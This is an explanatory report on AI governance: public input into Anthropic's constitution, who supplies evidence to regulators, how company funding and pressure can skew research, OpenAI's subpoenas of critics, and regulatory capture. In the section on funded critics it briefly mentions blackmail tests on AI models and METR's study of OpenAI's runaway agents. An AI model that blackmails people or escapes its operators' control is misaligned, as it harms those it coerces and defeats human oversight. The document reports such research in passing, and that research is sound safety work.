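Anthropic trains Claude partly on a "constitution", a written statement of how it should behave. In 2023 it worked with a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, to find out what the public would put in one. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes a sample of 1,002 American adults chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The organisers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because people in the pilots had submitted off-topic statements. Participants proposed 1,127 rules and cast 38,252 votes on them. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense and rules that training couldn't implement, which left 275.

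The method for choosing among these rules protected minorities. Software sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns, then scored each rule by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it. A rule that 90% of each group supported would score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. One that 99% of the first group and 60% of the second supported would score only 0.59, even if the first group were twice as large, so that 86% of all participants supported it. Huang and colleagues set the cut-off at about 0.72 so that the public's constitution would contain 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's.

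Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that about half of the concepts and values in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, including disability.

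These were test models, and Anthropic kept its own constitution for Claude. In March 2024, however, it added a principle encouraging respect for disability rights, drawn from this research, to Claude 3's constitution. This is the clearest case of the public's answers changing a commercial model, though it was one principle out of 95 ideas. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long explanatory document (Fortune, 2026), so the disability rights principle may no longer apply in the same form.

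In its later, much larger studies, Anthropic asked people for opinions instead of rules. After testing an AI interviewer on 1,250 professionals, it invited everyone with a Claude account to take part during one week in December 2025. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people from 159 countries did. Claude conducted the interviews and sorted the answers. About 27% of participants worried that AI was unreliable, 22% about jobs and the economy, and 15% about weak laws or oversight. All of them already used Claude and chose to take part, so this sample is worse evidence of what the public thinks than the 2023 one, even though it is 80 times larger. Anthropic says the interviews inform how it builds Claude and has planned a study of users' wellbeing, but it hasn't identified a specific change to the model.

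Anthropic had the polling company YouGov survey 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025, with quotas and weighting to match the population. Anthropic (2026) published the results on 12 June, including some unflattering to the industry. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, while 71% wanted the government involved.

Anthropic described its policy frameworks, which it had announced two days earlier, as "relevant to these findings", but didn't say that the findings had shaped them. Some of the answers are consistent with Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework. For example, 47% put legal liability for AI companies among their top three measures, and the framework rejects immunity for developers. But people most wanted government action on privacy (56%) and child safety (52%), and the framework's duties cover neither. Anthropic may have good reasons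 to treat catastrophic risks separately, but it could have explained why its priorities differed from the public's.

### Who brings evidence to regulators?

A US agency must consider comments on a proposed rule, and courts can overturn the rule if the agency ignored a significant objection. Agencies also issue requests for information, which invite comments in much the same way but create no such duty.

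Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied who supplies evidence through both routes. They collected 13,698 comments from 40 federal AI consultations, run by ten agencies, that had each led to some government response. They excluded comments under two pages, near-identical campaign letters and files with little readable text, which left 2,664. They used an AI model to extract the citations from each comment. In a check against comments the researchers had labelled by hand, about 80% of the citations it extracted were correct.

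| Type of commenter | All citations, compared with a business comment of the same length | Citations of research articles, on the same basis |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times as many | About 8 times |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 times | 3.4 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times | 5.6 times |
| Trade associations | 1.7 times | No clear difference |
| Individuals | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |

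Tran and colleagues counted how often commenters cited their own organisation's work. More than half of the commenters they checked did so at least once, but 38 accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Of those 38, 13 were civil society groups, ten were businesses and nine were universities. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry overwhelm regulators with information.

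That conclusion holds for citations, but it is weaker for Wagner's theory of information capture. The theory is about volume, and comparing comments of equal length removes differences in volume. A lab could also submit pages of its own unpublished test results, which might impress an official without adding a citation. The business category includes every kind of company, so the averages may not describe the frontier labs. The study also provides little evidence about ordinary people, because individuals wrote about 80% of the short comments that the researchers excluded.

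Tran and colleagues didn't measure whether the evidence changed any rule, but they cite others who have studied this. Some research has found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. In a study of 854 federal rules, the political scientist Alexander Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to build a record that will hold up in court. An agency that has to respond to comments can therefore still reject them, but commenters can read the response and challenge it.

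Outsiders can also obtain much of the record. When 146 comments were missing from the public files, Tran and colleagues requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. That law doesn't apply to private companies, so nobody can use it to see what people sent to OpenAI's inbox.

### What separates consultation from influence

A published record lets people compare what the public asked for with what the organisation did. Both labs published much of this record for their experiments with model behaviour, but OpenAI didn't for its policy inbox. Even a complete record can't show why an organisation rejected a popular idea, so a duty to give reasons matters too. OpenAI gave some reasons for rejecting changes to its Model Spec, but it chose which changes to discuss. An agency making a rule can't safely skip a serious objection just because it is awkward.

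It is harder to show that the decision could have gone the other way. OpenAI invited comments on a paper it had already published and didn't promise to revise it. An agency may also have made up its mind before asking for comments, but a proposed rule isn't binding until the agency finalizes it, so commenters know which decision they are trying to change.

A lab could create a similar opportunity by committing to how it will use the public's answers before it sees them. For example, Anthropic could have promised in 2023 to add every rule that scored above the cut-off to Claude's constitution, or to publish within 60 days a reason for each one it left out. It could still have reserved some safety questions for its own experts, as long as it listed those questions before anyone voted.

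## Do company money and pressure change what experts say?

Company money can shift the findings reported in a field without changing any expert's mind, because a company can choose which experts to support. The best evidence that sponsorship affects published results comes from medicine. In AI, researchers have documented many financial ties to technology companies but know much less about their effects.

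### Four routes of influence

Suppose an economist thinks AI is destroying entry-level jobs. An AI company that would prefer a different message could influence research on the subject in four ways:

1. **Persuasion.** The company funds her, and she comes to believe that the losses are small.
2. **Selection.** The company funds a colleague who already believed that, and he publishes more than she does.
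3. **Agenda-setting.** The company pays her to study retraining, so she has no time to study job losses.
4. **Self-censorship.** She finds large losses but delays or softens her paper, because she wants to keep her grant or her access to data.

Comparing a researcher's views before and after a grant could provide evidence of persuasion. It would miss selection, which changes nobody's views. Selection shows up only in the balance of work across a whole field, and agenda-setting shows up in the choice of topics. Self-censorship is the hardest to detect, since most of the evidence is in unpublished drafts. If a researcher truthfully says that a grant has never changed her conclusions, that rules out persuasion in her case but doesn't explain why the company chose her.

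### How funding can bias an honest field

Funders can change the balance of published views by choosing whom to support, which is called a selection effect. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes a deadly example. Around 1980, cardiologists disagreed about how to test drugs for irregular heartbeats. A Harvard group wanted to test whether patients lived longer, which took years. Others, including Joel Morganroth, measured whether the drugs suppressed irregular beats, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quicker measure, and it gradually became the default. One of these researchers, R. A. Winkle, lost his company contracts after he identified a potentially deadly side effect.

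In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs increased deaths. Estimates of the deaths they caused range from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands. Morganroth had held the same views before he worked with the companies, but their money made him more productive and more influential.

Holman and Bruner built a simulation to check whether selection alone could produce this result. In its main version:

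1. Twenty researchers compare a drug with no treatment. No treatment is better, with a 50% success rate against 45% for the drug.
2. Each researcher tests whichever option looks better so far, then updates their beliefs from their own results and those of colleagues they are in contact with.
3. They measure success in different ways, so the drug looks better to some than to others.
4. A company funds anyone whose method makes the drug's success rate look more than three percentage points too high. The money lets them run more trials.
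5. Researchers occasionally leave. Each newcomer copies the method of an existing researcher, and is more likely to copy a productive one.

Company money makes the group less likely to settle on the right answer, even though the researchers are entirely honest and the funding never directly affects their judgement. The effect disappears if all the researchers use the same method, because the company then has nobody to favour.

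A company can reduce the share of studies that find harm without changing any researcher's mind. In a simpler example, fifty researchers use a method that finds harm 60% of the time, and another fifty use one that finds it 30% of the time. If each publishes one study a year, 45% of the studies find harm. If a company then doubles the second group's output, 60 of 150 studies find harm, or 40%. If a new generation replaces the old one and chooses methods in proportion to output, two-thirds of researchers will use the second method. If those researchers are still twice as productive, the share falls to 36%, and to 33% after another generation.

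The true figure in this example could be 30%, in which case the company has moved the field towards the truth. Holman and Bruner assume that the company favours the wrong answer, so their model shows how selection can mislead a field, but not that company funding usually does.

More public money doesn't necessarily help. In Holman and Bruner's simulation, a public agency that funded the most productive researchers made the bias worse, because company money had helped many of them to become productive. The agency did better when it ignored company-funded work in judging applicants. The simple example gives similar results if a public agency pays for 50 extra studies before the new generation arrives:

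| How the agency spends its money | Share of all studies that find harm |
|---|---|
| No public money | 40% |
| On the most productive researchers, who all have company money | 37.5% |
| Equally, or by lottery, among all 100 researchers | About 41% |
| Only on researchers without company money | 45% |

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that the company in Holman and Bruner's model knows from the start which researchers have favourable methods. In their own simulation, the company had to learn this from the results of the scientists it funded. It still pulled the field away from the truth, and did so more easily when methods varied widely. Adding a second funder that chose scientists at random counteracted much of the effect. They also point out that an agency can't ignore company-funded work unless it knows which work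 companies funded.

AI research seems to meet the conditions for a selection effect. Different methods can produce very different answers, as they did with Anthropic's two figures for automation. Journals and universities reward productive researchers, and the labs choose the recipients in most of their own grant programmes. These conditions make a selection effect possible, but showing that one has occurred would take data on what funded and unfunded researchers believed before the labs awarded grants.

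### What sponsorship does in medicine

The strongest evidence from any field is a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. The review covers 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Two assessors selected the papers and extracted the data, and the team combined the results as risk ratios. A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of 100 studies with other sponsors favoured a product, about 64 of 100 company-sponsored studies would.

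| Outcome | Risk ratio for sponsored studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions. The confidence interval for harms is wide enough to include both a large bias and no bias.

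Poor methods don't explain the difference. Sponsored studies did as well as others on most standard checks, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, and her colleagues list other ways a sponsor can affect a study, including the framing of the question, the analysis, and the "spin" in the conclusions, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). A more innocent possibility is that companies pay for trials of products they already expect to work.

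The review compared studies and didn't follow researchers over time, so it can't show whether sponsors persuaded researchers or selected ones who already agreed with them. Its most suggestive finding is the mismatch between results and conclusions. If a company had merely backed a drug that worked, the results would be favourable, but the conclusions should still match them. Authors might overstate their results to please a sponsor, but the sponsor could also have picked authors who were already optimistic.

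*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reviewed 49 analysable animal studies of statins, which are cholesterol-lowering drugs, and found a similar mismatch between results and conclusions. Studies without company money estimated larger benefits from the drugs. Yet the conclusions favoured the drug in 18 of 19 studies with company money and 21 of 28 without it, though that difference could be due to chance. A company deciding whether to pay for human trials has good reason to want accurate animal data, so sponsorship may not bias every stage of research in the same way.

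The size of the association also varies. *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* found that studies with ties to the meat industry were 16 times more likely to reach favourable conclusions about meat. The 1.27 from medicine is therefore not a reliable estimate for AI. Medical trials also address similar questions with similar methods, so sponsored and independent trials are easier to compare than, say, two reports on AI policy.

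### Ties between companies and AI researchers

Concern about company money in AI is older than ChatGPT. In "The Grey Hoodie Project", first released in 2020, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. They found that a large majority of the computer science faculty they examined at four leading universities had at some point received money from a large technology company or worked for one, as Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) recount in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. This finding is evidence of close ties, but it treats a summer job ten years ago the same as a current grant. The data also predate most of the labs' current grant programmes.

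Casper and colleagues make a more specific complaint about a 2024 article in which 17 researchers argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments commit to strong AI policies. Five of the researchers had company ties that the article didn't disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI or software companies. The article later gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note didn't name those affiliations. Readers needed to know about these ties because a demand for more evidence can delay regulation. But the omission doesn't show that company ties changed anyone's view, and the other 12 authors signed the same article.

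Company-funded AI papers are also more likely to be highly cited. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) studied about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. This fits the part of Holman and Bruner's model in which funded researchers become more influential, but the same pattern would also appear if companies chose better researchers to fund.

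The evidence on agenda-setting is more direct. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared the generative AI papers of five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, with those of six American universities. The companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on training and testing models before release, and they had largely stopped studying bias. Only 4% of their papers dealt with high-stakes problems in use, such as medical errors, misinformation and persuasion, but the figure for universities was just 6%, so company control can't be the main reason for the neglect. Academics may avoid these subjects because the companies hold the data, which would be a subtler kind of agenda-setting, or because other topics are easier to publish.

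None of this work compares the findings of lab-funded and independent AI research, as Lundh and colleagues did for drugs. The closest 2026 study, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* by Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, examined 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for ties to Google, Meta, Microsoft or X through recent funding, work or collaboration. It found ties for 49% of the articles, but readers could have identified them from only 20%. Of the articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had ties.

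The study also found that articles with company ties received about twice as much attention from other researchers, policymakers and the media. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of company support. Articles with ties were unusually common in research on how users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. This pattern is consistent with companies steering attention from their products to their users.

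But Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell whether companies changed researchers' priorities or chose researchers whose priorities already suited them. Three other topics, including mental health, showed no imbalance, and the study didn't test whether company ties made findings more favourable. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also disclose a few ties of their own, such as conference stays that Google and Meta paid for on behalf of two of them.

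### Subpoenas, access and permission to publish

Companies can put pressure on people they don't fund. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it (NBC News, *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits*, 2025). One was Encode, which had worked on SB 53 and criticised OpenAI's restructuring. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served two subpoenas in early August, one to Encode and one to Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin.

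A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's subpoena to his home one evening as he and his wife sat down to dinner. In an account that thezvi reproduces in *OpenAI #15*, Calvin says OpenAI asked for all his private communications about SB 53. He waited to tell the story until Governor Newsom had signed the bill because he didn't want to distract from it.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the subpoenas were a routine part of its defence against Elon Musk's lawsuit. Encode had sided with Musk in that dispute, and OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were behind its critics. Kwon also said that using a sheriff's deputy was standard procedure and that OpenAI hadn't opposed SB 53 but had only commented on harmonising it with other standards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. (Quiroz-Gutierrez, by contrast,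 reports that OpenAI lobbied against the bill.)

The explanation is plausible for questions about money from Musk, because if he had secretly funded the campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, that would have been relevant to his lawsuit. It works less well for Calvin's messages about SB 53, which wasn't at issue in the lawsuit. It also fits some targets poorly, such as the Midas Project, a small watchdog group that received a similar demand covering its communications with journalists. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said the group had criticised Musk's AI company so harshly that it made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison", according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*.

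The subpoenas didn't silence these groups, since Encode, the Midas Project and the San Francisco Foundation all complained publicly. But Johnston said that insurers had refused to cover the Midas Project because of news reports about the subpoena. Other groups might have seen this and decided not to criticise OpenAI, though nobody can count the statements they didn't make. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, also criticised the subpoenas publicly, and wrote that doing so might endanger his whole career.

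Companies can also exert less visible pressure by controlling access. The Exchange economists must submit their work to OpenAI for review before publishing, and METR needed OpenAI's approval for its GPT-5 report. Companies' terms of use can also discourage unwelcome comparisons. When employees of Iterate.ai, a software company, tested 11 AI systems for *IBIB* (2026), they found that several providers' agreements restricted benchmarking.

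Meta has had extensive control of this kind over some social media research. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) describe a large study of the 2020 election in which academics worked with Meta, which had to approve every experimental design. The study's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". In a later project on teenagers' well-being, Meta agreed to share data with four outside laboratories but barred them from requesting the specific posts that the teenagers saw, so the project can't show whether harmful posts hurt anyone, however honest the researchers are.

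Researchers who collect data without permission face other risks. X, another company Musk controls, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate after it published research critical of the platform. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024, and X appealed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn that researchers who depend on a company's data may hesitate to publish findings from data they gathered independently, for fear of losing access.

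Company employees are the most exposed to pressure. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on AI ethics, left after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Her case and Tom Cunningham's departure from OpenAI are better evidence of pressure inside companies than of pressure on university researchers, who have other employers.

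### Funded critics and rival funders

Defenders of company funding can point to critics who receive it. OpenAI gave a grant to the institute that had just published Khan's critique, and Anthropic's fellows published their blackmail tests, which included Anthropic's own models. These cases are evidence against the idea that the labs buy agreement from everyone they fund. They are weaker evidence against selection, which can happen without critics disappearing. In the simple example, the 50 researchers who usually find harm publish as much as before but make up a smaller share of the field.

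Rival funders can also offset each other's influence. If a second funder doubled the output of the first group, the share of studies finding harm would return to 45%. AI has some of this competition, since philanthropies have paid for work by the labs' opponents. But funders offset each other only where they want different things, and the labs and the largest philanthropies share a focus on catastrophic risks.

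The best argument for company support is that some research is impossible without it. METR, for example, could not have studied OpenAI's runaway agents from outside the company. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* points out that industry holds most of the computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers that AI research needs. Even Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't want to ban collaboration, because it gives academics data they couldn't otherwise get and helps their ideas reach real products.

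But plenty of useful work costs little. *IBIB* needed $246 of computing to compare its 11 systems. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) needed about $70 for access to models, which a Swiss public grant covered. Researchers who can work this cheaply have little reason to accept conditions from a lab.

### Which routes would each remedy block?

Disclosure, pooled funds and funder-blind selection are common remedies in other fields or in proposals for AI. Under funder-blind selection, a panel chooses projects without knowing who will fund them, donors don't see the applications, and researchers learn who funded them only after they publish.

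| Remedy | Persuasion | Selection | Agenda-setting | Self-censorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Warns readers | Doesn't stop it, but helps others measure it | No | No |
| Pooled fund that the labs run | Weakens the tie to any one lab | No | No | Little |
| Pooled fund that an independent body runs | Partly | Yes | Only if the body also chooses the topics | For grants, but not for access |
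| Funder-blind selection | Mostly | Yes | Only if the panel also chooses the topics | For grants, but not for access |

Disclosure works best when someone has to act on it. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), the research organisation RAND gave reviewers the authors' full list of interests and asked whether the methods could have favoured anyone on it. A good disclosure form also covers more than cash. The one in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* includes free computing and access to models, which some AI researchers need more than money. But disclosure depends on researchers' honesty and memory, and the social media study suggests that more than half of the articles with company ties don't disclose them. Journals could check declarations against the labs' lists of grant recipients, if the labs published complete lists.

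Disclosure can't correct a selection effect, because a field could disclose every grant and still produce 36% instead of 45%. But it does make other remedies possible, because a public agency has to know who has received company money before it can set aside company-funded work or support researchers without such funding.

Mixed funding may reduce bias, but probably not by much if companies still have a say. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 prominent company-funded trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by companies and 80% of those that also had other funders. Part of that gap could reflect which trials companies choose to fund alone. For AI, who runs a fund matters more than how many companies contribute to it. By that measure, the Alignment Project is better protected from company influence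 than the AI Safety Fund, which the labs' own industry body runs.

Funder-blind selection would more completely prevent companies from choosing which researchers get their money. If the company in the simple example had put the same money into a lottery open to all 100 researchers, the share of studies finding harm would have stayed at 45%. A panel can first remove weak proposals so that the lottery doesn't fund bad research. It is harder to keep researchers from guessing who paid. If OpenAI and Anthropic were the only donors to a fund, a researcher who didn't know which of them had paid for a project would still have little reason to feel free to criticise either.

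Regulators could also reduce selection by narrowing the range of acceptable methods. Beyermann argues in *Bending pharmaceutical science* that drug approval rules do this, since companies gain less from choosing favourable researchers if everyone has to run the same kind of trial. But if regulators pick the wrong method, the whole field will make the same mistake. Experts still disagree on how to measure loss of control in AI, so it is too early to require a single test.

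None of these remedies protects a researcher who depends on a lab's models or data. A contract could protect the researcher by guaranteeing access for a fixed period, such as three years, regardless of what they publish. The remedies above also wouldn't have helped Encode, which OpenAI didn't fund. A court can narrow an overly broad subpoena, but a small nonprofit has to find a lawyer to ask for that.

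## Is this regulatory capture?

On the public evidence, neither the narrowing of SB 53 nor the labs' support for frontier-only federal rules meets all three parts of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Some critics who allege capture think the labs want rules that are too weak, while others think they want rules too strict for their rivals to survive. The labs say they are sharing knowledge that lawmakers need and asking for rules that would cost them money. Rivalry between the companies could also explain much of what they do.

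### Critics who see capture

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius et al., 2026) argues that AI companies and governments have together weakened oversight so much that policymakers should treat the situation as an emergency. It says that companies disregard existing laws, lobby against new ones and persuade officials that regulation stifles innovation. For example, it says that successive drafts diluted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI until protections for human rights were optional. Salvaggio, writing in Tech Policy Press, and Nemitz make the narrower charge that OpenAI praises oversight in policy papers and fights it in legislatures.

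*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies can use the language of safety against oversight. A lab that publishes its own evaluations and benchmarks can present them as the solution, and lawmakers may then settle for voluntary standards that the industry controls. The White House Accord fits this argument well, because the companies will develop the standards themselves and face no penalties. SB 53 fits it less well, because it turned voluntary safety frameworks into a legal duty.

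David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, sees strict rules as the danger. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for the labs to slow down together, with outside evaluators inside each company and an exemption from antitrust law. Sacks replied that OpenAI and Anthropic were a duopoly and could slow down without anyone's permission. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" (Townhall, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*).

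Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) repeats the argument that audit costs protect established companies from competitors, and says Meta's open models are the competitor most at risk. Those models trail the best closed models by about four months, and a federal approval process could keep them behind. The column's historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years without approving a new major carrier.

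The column also points out that Amodei's September essay didn't mention product liability, which would cost Anthropic more the more harm its products did. But Anthropic has asked for the rule that the critics said it was avoiding. Its June framework had already rejected immunity for developers, and in November Amodei wrote that regulation should not weaken existing liability, in a passage thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

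*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) questions the sincerity of some accusations of capture, particularly when companies accuse others in ways that suit their own interests. Its examples include statements by Andreessen Horowitz, which later became one of the main donors to Leading the Future.

### The labs' defence and their rivals' interests

Amodei argues for involving the labs partly because AI advances faster than political institutions act. In his June essay, he compared those institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He wrote that in four years AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If a legislature waited for independent research on each new model, a newer one would probably be out before it could act.

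The labs also have an answer to Sacks's question about why they need rules to slow down. A lab that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful one, whereas a common rule would slow its competitors too. In July 2026, employees of several labs signed an open letter about being able to control the pace of AI development. Anthropic endorsed it and said that society needed time to prepare, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Sacks replies that the two leaders could just agree with each other, but competitors who agree to limit development may break antitrust law. An antitrust exemption would allow such an agreement, but it would also let them coordinate in ways unrelated to safety.

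The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* offers some evidence against capture. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March 2026, and regulators don't usually punish companies that have captured them. So Anthropic probably didn't control the administration, but it could still have had influence in Congress or the states.

Much of the labs' conduct looks different if they are mainly fighting one another. OpenAI's president and Anthropic have funded opposing election groups, and AI companies took opposite sides in two disputes at the White House in 2026.

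In May Trump was about to sign an order giving the government access to advanced models for up to 90 days before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026) reports that he cancelled the ceremony after calls from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks, then in June signed a version that cut the period to 30 days. OpenAI had supported the original order. According to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, Musk and Meta denied stopping it and said the conversations with Trump took place after he had decided. Even if that is right, they could have influenced the version he signed.

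The other dispute was over an industry regulator, modelled on the one for American stockbrokers, that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed in July. The administration circulated a draft order to create one, but the effort stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Zuckerberg, Musk and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had each lobbied Trump against the idea because they feared it would entrench OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Celebitchy's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang convinced Trump to block AI regulatory agency*.

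Rivalry between companies explains these disputes better than a shared industry interest does. It explains Huang's position less well, because Nvidia sells chips to AI companies and doesn't compete with OpenAI or Anthropic to build the best model. He may have worried more that slower development would reduce chip sales. Rivalry also doesn't rule out capture, because the outcome can harm the public no matter which company gets its way.

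### What two studies of capture measured

Birhane and colleagues drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles. The articles came from two sources:

| | Articles the researchers had shared | Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 25 | 75 |
| Selection | Random draw from 100 that they had collected and discussed | Searches covering three AI summits and the EU's negotiations on its AI Act, filtered by title and then sampled |
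| Instances of mechanisms | 79 | 170 |
| Instances per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Share of articles with lobbying | 40% | 3% |

Two members of the team read each article independently. They recorded exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, at least one in common for another 44, and none in common for 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. This procedure is reasonable, but the low initial agreement suggests the mechanisms are hard to recognise consistently.

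In the two most common kinds of mechanism, companies tried to shape public debate and knowledge, for example by playing down risks, or disregarded or misinterpreted existing laws on privacy, copyright, competition and labour. Nearly half of the articles contained an argument that could justify capture. The most frequent argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15%.

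The 249 instances don't measure how often capture succeeds, because the researchers counted attempts regardless of outcome. For example, a report of lobbying for the moratorium on state AI laws would count even though the moratorium failed. The researchers would also miss a private meeting that stopped a bill if no journalist reported it. The totals depend heavily on which articles the researchers read, as the figures for lobbying show.

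To estimate a success rate, researchers would need a list of attempts that included unreported ones, the result of each, and some idea of what the rule would have been without the attempt. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture or its causes. Their list includes some ordinary political activity, such as complaining in public about unfair rules. The Reuters articles stop in March 2025, before SB 53 became law and the labs published their federal plans.

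Wei and colleagues asked experts about capture instead. They conducted 17 interviews in early 2024 with people in government, research and civil society, none of whom then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. The experts most often named these channels of influence:

| Channel | Interviews | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering discussion towards some risks and away from others |
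| Advocacy | 13 | Meeting legislators privately or testifying at hearings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding a laboratory whose work then informs policy |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about how a company trained a model |

Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. This doesn't contradict Birhane and colleagues' results, because Wei and colleagues defined capture as an outcome that harms the public interest, not as an attempt to influence policy. The channels are ranked by how many interviews they came up in, so the ranking is evidence of what experts worried about, not of which channel works best. Wei and colleagues also chose their experts partly through personal referrals and interviewed nobody from the labs.

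Most of the experts feared weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed whether companies might use regulation against competitors. One of these three said that AI developers weren't seeking such an advantage because they had not yet sold their products successfully. That reason no longer holds, since Anthropic is now worth more than $1 trillion. But another said that regulatory costs were no real barrier to companies spending billions of dollars on a training run, and that argument is at least as good today.

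A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors would have to match it. OpenAI's request to California in August 2026 fits this explanation, since OpenAI was already adopting similar safeguards.

### The test applied to two cases

The table below applies each part of Carpenter and Moss's test to the two cases. For SB 53, the most suspicious change is the removal of compulsory audits.

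| Part of the test | Removal of audits from SB 53 | Frontier-only federal rules |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of the public interest | Met: independent checks on companies whose models could cause a catastrophe | Met, but critics and labs give conflicting definitions |
| A shift towards the industry's interest | Partly met | Not met, because Congress has passed no such law |
| Intent and action by the industry | Not shown for the audits | Mostly met, because OpenAI and Anthropic openly seek these rules |

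Removing audits from SB 53 served the developers' interest by saving them money and sparing them scrutiny. It may also have deprived the public of some useful information. Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate policy of its own, a practice that thezvi criticises as one submission for the law and another "for real". An auditor could have checked whether the SB 53 framework described what the company did.

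But Governor Newsom might have vetoed a bill with audits, as he vetoed SB 1047. In that case, the public was probably better off with the weaker law, SB 53. Evidence of intent is also missing, because nobody has published a request from a lab to remove the audits. Even if someone did, this would be weak capture, because SB 53 still does some good. The remedy would be to restore the audits.

For federal rules, the evidence of action is plentiful and there is no result to judge. The FRONTIER Act, in its July version, shows how much any future verdict would depend on the definition of the public interest:

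- **Open competition.** Sacks and the defenders of open models would ask whether the law kept newcomers out. The bill reserves its heaviest duties for the very largest companies, so it would do little to stop a start-up. Anthropic's own proposal is more open to this objection, because it could impose all its duties on a rival with no revenue.
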